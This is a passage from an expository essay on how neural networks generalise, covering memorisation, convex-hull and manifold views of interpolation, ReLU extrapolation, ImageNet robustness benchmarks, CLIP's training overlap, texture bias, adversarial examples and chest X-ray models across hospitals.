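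Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that memorising may also be necessary when the data contain many rare kinds of example. Suppose the training data include one photograph of an old yellow stop sign. One example isn't enough to determine whether this is a real but rare kind of sign or a labelling mistake. Memorising it does little harm if it is a mistake, because few new photographs will resemble it, but if it is a real kind, memorising it is the only way to get the next yellow sign right.

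Such cases can add up. A kind that makes up one in $n$ of all photographs has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in a training set of $n$. If kinds this rare together make up a fifth of all photographs, about 7% of new photographs belong to a kind with exactly one training example. A learner that dismissed every one-off as noise would have to guess on all of them. Memorising here serves generalisation, because the stored example is useful only if the learner applies it to photographs that are similar but not identical. But under the same assumptions, another 7% or so of new photographs belong to kinds with no training example, so the learner has nothing to memorise for them.

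### The convex hull

People who say that networks interpolate but cannot extrapolate need a way to tell which of the two a network is doing. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a geometric test. A network interpolates when the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolates when it lies outside. The convex hull of the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ contains every weighted average of them:

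$$x = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_N x_N, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_N = 1$$

If each input is a single number, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. If each input is a pair of numbers, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points.

A photograph consists of thousands of numbers. It is outside the hull if even one weighted combination of those numbers comes out more extreme than it does for every training photograph. More numbers allow more combinations, and so more ways to be outside. Balestriero and colleagues make this precise with a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As they state it, when $d$ is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier ones if

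$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost certainly falls inside if $N$ is larger. For $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion points. The largest training set in their own tests had about a million pictures.

The second half of that statement appears to be wrong, but correcting it strengthens their conclusion. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) calculates the fraction of the ball that the hull fills, which is also the chance that a new point lands inside the hull. The number of points needed grows roughly like $d^{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The formula is exact only in the limit of very many dimensions, but for 100 dimensions it suggests that with 11 trillion points, a new point would have about one chance in a trillion of landing inside. An even chance would take about $10^{93}$ points, more than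 the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Real photographs are not scattered evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections. They counted how many test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures when they used only some of each picture's pixels. As they used more pixels, the share fell towards zero well before they reached whole pictures. It also fell as they added features when they replaced the pixels with features computed by a trained network. With ten of the network's 512 features, chosen at random, about 90% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were inside the hull. With twenty features the share was 26%, and with thirty it was 1%.

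On this definition, networks extrapolate on almost every new input, including ordinary photographs from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) made the same point earlier. Networks classify most such photographs correctly, so the claim that they fail whenever they extrapolate is false if "extrapolate" means leaving the hull. Their success on these photographs doesn't show that they handle novelty well, because the hull is a poor measure of novelty. Balestriero and colleagues call for a better one.

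### The surface on which natural data lie

Chollet's measure starts from the fact that most combinations of pixels look like static. Photographs of one stop sign differ mainly in a few respects, such as the camera's distance and angle and the direction of the light. Changing these gradually moves the photograph along a manifold, a curved surface with only a few dimensions inside a space with thousands. Averaging two photographs with the sign in different places produces a double exposure with two faint signs. This image is inside the convex hull but off the manifold, because no ordinary photograph looks like that.

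In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet writes that networks interpolate on this surface, so they can cope with new camera angles and lighting if the training data vary widely in both. He calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with people's ability to handle situations about which they have little or no data.

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this argument and showed that new points can still fall outside the hull when the data lie on a curved surface with few dimensions. A circle, for example, has only one dimension, but no point on it lies inside the hull of other points on it, because the straight line between any two of them cuts across the interior. Measured along the circle, however, a new point can lie between two old ones. Both sides can accept this geometry, but they disagree about which measurement predicts when a network will be right.

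Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this experimentally. He trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and recorded the activity of the 128 units in the layer just before each network's output. He then trained a second network to compress those 128 numbers into a few and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, kept enough information for the original network to classify as accurately as before. In this compressed space, most test pictures were inside the convex hull of the training pictures.

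That finding is weaker than it sounds because, with only eight dimensions, tens of thousands of training pictures will surround most new ones almost automatically. Compression can also make points look surrounded when they are not. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and used eight popular techniques to flatten them into two dimensions. Many corners then seemed to be surrounded. Bonnasse-Gahot did, however, check that his compression preserved the information needed for classification.

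His more useful result came from using sixteen numbers instead of eight, which left only about half of the test pictures inside the hull and let him compare the two halves. Being inside the hull was an unreliable predictor of whether the network classified a picture correctly, and distance to the nearest training picture was a better one. The network was likely to be right about a picture just outside the hull but near a training example, and more likely to be wrong about one inside the hull but far from any example. The pattern was stronger in the better networks. The result supports Chollet's idea of local generalisation, although the networks were small, the pictures were tiny, and one weak type of network departed from the pattern on some measures of distance.

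Freeborn concludes that both accounts are probably right, which seems correct as a description of the geometry. He adds that networks are likely to do badly beyond the surface. The surface account is more useful for predicting when a network will fail, because distance on the surface at least separates easier cases from harder ones. Nearly every new input is outside the hull, so knowing that an input is outside it is almost no help in predicting failure.

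### Beyond the edge

A small example shows what can happen when a network receives inputs outside its training range. Suppose a network is trained to return $x^2$ for a number $x$, using only examples between 0 and 1. Its units use the common rule $\max(0, wx + b)$, whose graph is a flat line joined to a sloping one. Adding up many such units produces a chain of straight pieces, and with enough pieces the chain follows the curve closely between 0 and 1.

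Training has no reason to put any bends beyond 1, because there are no examples there to correct. The last piece simply carries on. The curve's slope at 1 is 2, so the network continues along roughly

$$y = 1 + 2(x - 1) = 2x - 1$$

At $x = 3$ it gives about 5, but the right answer is 9. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so this is like a system that learned from speeds up to 30 miles per hour and is then used at 90. It would predict a braking distance five times as long as at 30, when the real distance is nine times as long.

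The error is $x^2 - (2x - 1)$, which equals $(x - 1)^2$. At $x = 1.1$ this is only 0.01, so the network is still nearly right just beyond the training data. The error keeps growing with distance, and nothing in the network's output indicates this. The example also shows the no-free-lunch problem, because a curve that keeps bending and a curve that straightens out at 1 fit the training examples equally well. The network continues in a straight line because of how it is built, and it would have extrapolated very well if the true relationship had straightened out too.

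Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the outputs of plain networks with ReLU units quickly approach straight lines in every direction away from the origin. These networks therefore fail to extrapolate most nonlinear relationships. The proof concerns networks with very many parameters, and the paper's experiments agreed with it across several training settings.

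Xu and colleagues also studied graph neural networks, which work on items and the links between them, such as junctions and roads. These networks have had some success at extrapolating on harder tasks, such as finding the shortest route. To find the distance to a junction, one takes the distance to each neighboring junction, adds the length of the road connecting the two, and chooses the smallest total. A plain network extrapolates badly on choosing the smallest. If engineers build that step into the design, the trained parts only have to learn to add. Addition continues in a straight line, so the network can handle longer roads and larger maps than it trained on.

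Engineers can use the same method for the squares by supplying $x^2$ as an additional input. The network then only has to learn to copy that input, and a network that does so gives 9 when $x$ is 3. But the engineers must already know that squares matter, which resembles Gill Pratt's complaint about the skateboarders. Nobody knows what input would play the same role in recognising a road worker or judging a pedestrian's intentions.

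Marcus's network, which had to copy numbers after training only on even ones, failed for a similar reason. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the weights attached to the last digit kept their random starting values, and the network could not respond usefully when an odd number put a 1 there. A network that used the same weights for every digit would have learned from the other positions how to copy a 1. The failure is real, but it is specific to designs that treat each digit separately. Convolutional networks share weights across positions largely for this reason.

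### Whether a road scene is on the surface

In the example with squares, 3 is plainly outside the range from 0 to 1, but nobody can make the same check for a road scene, because nobody can write down the surface that a driving network has learned. The theory's guarantees cover only the average error over inputs from a fixed source. If a recogniser makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen test photographs, an engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate on photographs from the same source is below about 0.03%. The engineer still can't tell from this whether a particular photograph of a hand-held sign is one of the errors. The bound also stops applying when the source changes, for example when winter comes.

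Measuring a scene's distance from the training data doesn't solve this, because the answer again depends on which features one compares. Almost every scene looks new when compared by pixels, but a new scene can look familiar when compared by a network's own features. Chollet's textbook mentions a network that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. The sofa is presumably very close to the training pictures of leopards in the features that produced this mistake, so a distance check based on those features would not have flagged it. A stop sign on an advertisement could pass the check for the same reason.

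The idea fits any result, and so predicts nothing, if people decide only afterwards that the scenes the car handled well were on the surface and the ones it got wrong were off it. Even careful use of the geometry has led to bad forecasts. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on The Keras Blog, Chollet argued that a deep-learning model is "just" a chain of simple geometric transformations, and concluded that programming was out of its reach however much data it had. Language models are still chains of such transformations, and they now write working programs from plain descriptions. The geometry doesn't determine how far a surface learned from a very large amount of data will extend. A road worker holding a stop sign in falling snow may be well within the range of one car's software and far outside another's, and engineers can find out only by testing both.

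## Tests of image recognition on new and degraded pictures

Researchers test a network on unfamiliar pictures by changing the pictures in a known way and keeping the categories the same, so a fall in accuracy must come from the pictures. Most of these tests start from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Its standard version has about 1.2 million photographs for training and another 50,000 for testing, in 1,000 categories such as goldfish and fire trucks. The best-known tests date from 2018 and 2019, and their scores describe the networks of that time.

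### New photographs of the same kind

The mildest test uses new pictures that are not deliberately made different from the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the old ones, and paid online workers to confirm what each picture showed. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten for each category.

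Every network was less accurate on the new test set. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one point of this. The newest networks tended to lose slightly less than older ones, and the ranking barely changed. This counts against the suspicion that years of competition had tuned networks to the particular pictures in the old test set, because the newest networks should then have lost the most.

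Much of the fall came from the choice of photographs for the new set. Recht and colleagues had recorded how often workers picked each candidate picture as an example of its category. When they made another test set from the pictures workers picked most often, average accuracy was two points higher than on the original set. The choice among correctly labelled photographs from the same website could therefore change accuracy by about 14 points.

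They had tried to prevent this by matching the new pictures to the old ones on how often workers picked them. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching, which they explain with coins. If you flip many fair coins ten times each, a few may land heads every time and look two-headed. Similarly, Flickr's pool contains many doubtful pictures, and a few of them will do well with ten workers by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the workers picked the old ones 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for the flaw, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

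Even the lower scores are far too high to fit the crudest lookup reading, as scores on new photographs generally are. The networks did worse on slightly less typical pictures, which gives the interpolation reading some support. In a small side experiment with CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, even among those hardest for the networks. This suggests that the new pictures weren't just harder for everyone.

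### Noise, blur and snow

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged existing pictures to avoid the problem of choosing new ones. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five strengths. The damage includes electronic noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and pixelation. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train networks on ImageNet-C.

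Some kinds of damage are harder to see through than others, so they scored each network against AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on damage of kind $c$ at strength $s$, its score for that kind of damage is

$$\mathrm{CE}_{c}^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Each score gives a network's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's. On clean pictures, a later network, ResNet-50, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet. Its average score over the 15 kinds of damage was 77%, with 78% for snow and 89% for frosted-glass blur. ResNet-50 was still better on damaged pictures, but its lead was about half as large. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the damage added, ResNet-50 was no more robust than AlexNet, so years of progress on clean photographs had apparently done little to improve robustness.

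Both the surface-cue reading and the interpolation reading predict trouble with damaged pictures. Earlier retraining experiments, summarised by Hendrycks and Dietterich, distinguish the two better. Researchers gave networks extra training on one kind of blur, but the improvement did not carry over to other kinds. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2017 that training on specific distortions did not generalise either. Each network improved on the damage it had trained on but stayed unreliable on the rest, as the interpolation reading predicts.

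However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found several changes in design and method that reduced this weakness without training networks on the kinds of damage used in the test. Computer-generated snow also only approximates real snow, which researchers have studied more directly in driving experiments.

### Odd rooms and odd angles

People who post photographs online usually show things the right way up and in their usual places. To avoid these habits in the test pictures for *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. Instructions on the worker's phone gave a random choice of one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and an animated box showed how to turn the object. A worker might have to lay a chair on its side in the bathroom and photograph it from above.

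After checking, the team kept 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, of which 113 also appear in ImageNet. In the shared categories, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet's own. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, got 29% right. Seven people scored around 95% in a preliminary check, though they were asked which objects were in the scene, which is a slightly different question. The pictures were easy in other ways, since most objects were in the centre and in plain view.

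Barbu and colleagues also tried to work out which change lowered the network's accuracy. For each category, they ranked the rooms by accuracy, then averaged the rankings over all categories. The gap between the best and worst rooms was about 15 points. The same method gave gaps of about 20 points for rotation and 15 for camera angle. They write that if room, rotation and camera angle made no difference, the results would have been fairly uniform.

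Sorting results from best to worst creates a gap even when the differences are pure luck. With about 160 pictures in a category, each room has about 40, and at the network's level of accuracy, chance alone would put more than ten percentage points between the best and worst of four rooms. The overall fall in accuracy is far too large to be explained this way. But the breakdown by room is poor evidence on whether the networks relied on kitchens to recognise kettles (the surface-cue reading) or had seen too few kettles from above (the interpolation reading).

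In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, on detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects shown against a plain background. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were street items such as traffic lights. From ordinary angles, the network named 83% correctly, slightly better than its score on real photographs, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a serious problem. The researchers then gave each object random rotations, positions and distances from the camera. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09% of these poses.

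That number is easy to overstate, because many of the poses would be hard for anyone. A very distant object may cover few pixels, and a very close one may not fit in the picture. The effect of small turns is more informative. Turning an object about 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network recognised could be enough to produce a wrong answer. Over all the random poses, the network gave the 30 objects 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. It made far fewer errors on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. These results fit the interpolation reading well, because there was no background to mislead the network, and ImageNet contains many pictures of upright school buses but presumably very few of overturned ones.

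Alcorn and colleagues then added the troublesome poses to the training data, but this didn't help the network much with other objects of the same categories. It had perhaps learned only what one particular bus looks like upside down, not buses in general. But one 3D object per category is very little to learn from, and the researchers accept that many more might have worked.

### Accuracy on the line

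The networks that Recht and colleagues tested all lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, but a network's score on the old test set predicts its score on the new one quite precisely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this holds, using more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of new data, including satellite pictures from later years and photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. For 219 models on ImageNetV2, a straight line relating old scores to new ones accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new scores.

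The line is straightest on a scale that stretches the differences between scores near 0% and near 100%. The scale replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area under it to the left. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, which is from 0.95 to 0.59 on this scale, and AlexNet fell from 0.16 to −0.15. Both lost about a third of a unit, although the best network was far more accurate than AlexNet.

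Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each network has a skill $s$, and

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(s - \tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of the bell curve to the left of a given point. If the new pictures are harder on average by some fixed amount, every network slides down the stretched scale by the same distance, like students who sit a harder version of an exam. They present this as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

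Miller and colleagues also tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, which work just as the lookup reading describes, and these fall on the same line as the neural networks. Falling on the line therefore doesn't show whether a system works by lookup, even though one might expect a system of stored answers to lose most of its accuracy on new data rather than a little.

For many kinds of change, networks that score higher on familiar pictures also score higher on new ones. This pattern is evidence against a stronger version of the critics' claim, that success on familiar pictures does not predict success on new ones at all. There are exceptions, including a worrying one from a test on breast-cancer tissue. Networks learned to spot tumours in samples from some hospitals and were then tested on samples from another hospital, which had stained and scanned its slides differently. Networks that scored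 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one, so the first score would not have helped a hospital choose between them.

Random noise on CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the pattern, and a line explained only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, the figure rose to 93%. So the kind of change matters as well as its size, and nobody has a general way to predict which changes will preserve the linear pattern.

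### CLIP and the question of overlap

For several years, almost no method made networks clearly more accurate on new pictures than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Then in 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the web to pick out each picture's own caption from among others. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with a short text for each category and chooses the closest match, so it needs no training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that it shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven altered versions of the task by up to 75%. According to *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), the largest CLIP was the first model of its type with robustness comparable to people's across many such tests, though with some loss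 of accuracy on ImageNet itself.

Researchers express this kind of gain as effective robustness, which is the distance above the line. If $\beta$ is the line that gives the accuracy on new pictures expected from a network's accuracy on the old ones, then for a network $f$

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

An ordinary network that scores 75% on ImageNet scores about 63% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 12 points. CLIP models drop about 6 points, so one that scored 75% on ImageNet would score about 69% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness is the 6-point difference between its ImageNetV2 score and the ordinary network's.

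CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested which of them made it more robust. To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs, then trained one network on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The text added no robustness. They also turned the captions of 15 million web pictures into plain labels by searching them for category names. Training on these labels without a language model came close to CLIP-style training. The size of the training collection alone could not be the cause either, because earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a collection lowers a network's accuracy but keeps it on the same line.

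They concluded that CLIP was robust because its training pictures were more varied. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* argues that they give captions too little credit, and their test of captions did use weak networks. Even with all the recovered text, the network trained with captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. The role of variety still seems well supported, but it raises the question of whether the test pictures were new to CLIP at all. One standard test uses black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories. Sketches are new to a network trained on photographs, but CLIP's training pictures came from the web, where sketches are common.

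In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, the web collection used to train an open version of CLIP, and found near-copies of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training data. CLIP correctly identified about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there. This difference alone doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, because a sketch that many websites have copied may also be unusually clear.

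They therefore removed the overlap and retrained CLIP. For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and deleted every web picture that resembled the test picture more closely than that photograph did. The retrained CLIP had no closer matches to the test pictures in its training data than an ordinary ImageNet network has. Its accuracy fell on some of the tests but stayed high overall, so looking up near-copies can't explain most of CLIP's success.

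The follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed a whole style from the training data instead of close matches. It separated out about 57 million natural photographs and about 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. At every training size tested, CLIP models trained only on the photographs did much worse on renditions than models trained on equally large mixed samples, even though renditions made up only an estimated 8 to 14% of the mixed data. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions greatly changed accuracy on renditions.

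The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognize a sketch without having trained on anything close to it, as long as it has trained on other sketches. Most of its apparent robustness to new kinds of picture was good performance on unseen examples of familiar kinds. This supports the interpolation reading, though the familiar range can be very wide. A high score on one of these tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was in the training data.

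### People and networks on the same pictures

Critics often assume that people would cope with such pictures easily, which experiments can test. In their 2017 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues showed noisy and warped pictures to people and networks, and found that they made different kinds of error. In 2021, researchers were citing newer work by the same group as evidence that networks could outperform people on distortions the networks had not trained on. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) points out that most such tests use local distortions, such as blur or changes of colour and texture, which leave the overall arrangement of the picture alone. Its experiments showed objects from unusual viewpoints instead.

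In one study, researchers made pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, and showed them to 24 people and a range of AI models. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would score 50%. With the objects upright, four of five pure vision networks made no mistakes and the fifth made one. With the objects rotated, people with unlimited time scored 98.9%, and the best of the five networks scored 70.1%.

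The choice of pictures was somewhat unfair to the networks, because nearly half of the rotated views were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had already got wrong. On the remaining views, the best vision network scored 82% and people scored close to 100%, so the gap was smaller but still real. EfficientNet had trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, and it failed on 14.5% of random rotations. Alcorn and colleagues had reported a 97% failure rate six years earlier, but their test also moved the objects around and far from the camera, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

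Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The versions of GPT-4 and Claude they tried did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, as the vision-only networks had. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7% of the rotated objects right, almost the same as people. Gemini also learned from data, so on the broad reading it is as much a pattern matcher as the networks that failed. The test can't show why Gemini did so well. Google may have trained it on more pictures of objects at odd angles, or the model may have learned something more general about how objects look when they turn.

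When people saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds before a flickering pattern replaced it, they still did well on upright objects, but their accuracy on rotated ones fell towards that of the networks. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that recognising an object in an odd pose takes extra mental steps, which need time. The networks they tested pass each picture through their layers once and cannot spend longer on a difficult one.

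Similar scores don't mean that hurried people and networks work in the same way. To compare their mistakes, Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by luck. If two observers are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

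of the pictures. If the share actually observed is $c_{\text{obs}}$, the error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two observers who are each right 90% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 82%, $\kappa$ is 0, and if they agree on 91%, it is 0.5. By this measure, even people who had only glimpsed the pictures made different mistakes from the networks.

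Work on monkeys is sometimes cited as further evidence of the difference, but it tested how well a model predicts brain activity, and a network could fail at that and still recognise objects. Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize* describes how researchers recorded the activity of brain cells in seven macaques as they looked at thousands of pictures. A model based on deep networks predicted this activity well under familiar conditions, but only about 20% as well after changes in contrast, colour and the like. The poor predictions may be due to the simple formula that the researchers had to fit to link the network's features to the cells.

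A person and a network that make different mistakes might catch each other's errors when they check the same pictures. But *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that in many fields, people and AI working together have so far done worse than the better of the two alone.

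## Tests for reliance on the wrong cues

To test whether a network relies on a shortcut, like the red octagon in the stop-sign example, experimenters make pictures in which the suspected cue and the real feature point to different answers. A loss of accuracy on new pictures isn't enough evidence on its own, because it can have other causes.

### How training produces a shortcut

Suppose engineers train a network to tell cows from other animals, using 1,000 photographs of each. In 950 of the cow photographs the animal is standing on grass, but this is true of only 50 of the others. Grass alone then gives the right answer for 95% of the photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a formula for the usefulness of such a feature. Let $y$ be 1 for a cow and −1 for any other animal, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if picture $x$ contains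 grass and −1 if it doesn't. The usefulness of grass is the average of their product:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,]$$

The product is 1 when grass gives the right answer and −1 when it gives the wrong one, so here $\rho = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. Ordinary training favours any feature that is useful in this sense on the training data, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. In photographs of cows on beaches and horses in meadows, the usefulness of grass would be negative.

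If every cow in a photo collection stood on grass and no other animal did, a network that detected only grass would make no training errors, so training wouldn't correct it. A photo of a cow on a beach would expose the problem, but a test set split from the same collection wouldn't, because its cows would stand on grass too.

### Cats with elephant skin

A common explanation of image recognition was that networks combine edges into larger and larger shapes until they can identify the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested this against the possibility that networks rely mainly on surface texture, such as fur or skin. They first removed the texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse than people on these, but the result was ambiguous because the networks had trained on photographs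 and might have failed on any kind of drawing.

The researchers therefore made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the test had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

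When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 42.9% for AlexNet, the highest of the networks. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, which were fairly common because some of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

Texture may be a legitimate cue, since no real animal has a cat's shape and an elephant's skin. It also works well enough on ImageNet that a network trained there can do well without learning much about shapes. Geirhos and colleagues cite a modified network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain the outline of most objects. Its top five guesses still included the right category for 70% of ImageNet's test photographs.

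To change this, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made texture useless as a cue. The small-patch network scored only 10% when trained and tested on these pictures. A ResNet-50 with the same design as before chose shape about 81% of the time after training on them.

This training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Another ResNet-50, trained on both collections and then again on the ordinary one, reached 76.7%. The network trained only on repainted pictures also did better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion in the test, including noise and low contrast, though it did worse on blur. It had not trained on any of these distortions. In the retraining experiments on noise and blur described earlier, training on one kind of damage had not helped with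 other kinds. Removing a cue that many kinds of damage destroy may help more widely than training on each kind.

A network cannot use texture to judge whether two irregular outlines are identical. Nautilus' *Same or Different?* describes tests of this task. In 2021, the cognitive scientists Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers trained networks to do it almost perfectly, then made small changes to the drawings. Thickening the lines from one pixel to two often reduced accuracy to barely above chance. Puebla thinks convolutional networks are very unlikely to solve this problem by themselves. Christina Funke, who had worked on the same task, agrees that the tested networks had not learned the general idea of sameness, but warns against concluding that no convolutional network can.

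### Features that people do not notice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. For a picture, the attacker uses much the same arithmetic as training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the network's parameters. Each pixel is changed slightly to raise the wrong answer's score. Other networks often get the altered picture wrong too, including ones with a different design.

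Ilyas and colleagues tested whether these errors arise because networks use faint patterns that do help predict the answer. Researchers had often treated the errors as accidents, caused by the huge number of possible pictures or by quirks of one training set. For each photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set, the team picked a category at random. If the photograph showed a dog and the category was "cat", they altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked like photographs with random labels.

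They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network with ordinary training. In the earlier experiment with truly random labels, networks did no better than guessing, which scores 10%.

The alterations could have weakly linked the visible content of the pictures to the new labels, which might have helped the network a little. A second version of the experiment ruled this out by giving all the dogs the same wrong label, all the ships another, and so on. A network that learned from what people can see would then have given wrong answers on the ordinary test, but the new network got 43.7% right.

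These results count strongly against the idea that networks merely memorise. By any measure of resemblance based on what people see, the stored pictures most like a new dog would all have had the wrong label, so the network could only have succeeded by learning faint patterns that also occur in photographs it had never seen. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) likewise concludes that such features are not just noise in one training set. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial images. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the images, so people may be able to detect some of what the networks use.

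The same features make a network fragile. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robustly useful if it still predicts the answer after the most damaging change that an attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to picture $x$, such as those too small to notice. The faint features are useful by the first test but not by this one, because a tiny change can make them indicate the wrong answer. A network that relies on them can therefore be very accurate on new photographs and still be easy to fool. Critics who expect this fragility are right, but it does not come from a failure to generalise to ordinary unseen photographs.

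Ilyas and colleagues don't claim to explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built some that don't depend on useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, the idea that networks represent more features than they have units, so the features interfere with one another.

### Chest X-rays

Researchers can look for shortcuts in medical imaging without making artificial images, because hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients and the way they take X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from the same hospitals and from elsewhere, including a group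 of hospitals in Indiana.

They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | New X-rays, same source | X-rays from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
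| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The networks did significantly worse elsewhere in three of these five comparisons. The exceptions were the Indiana results of the two networks trained on a single source.

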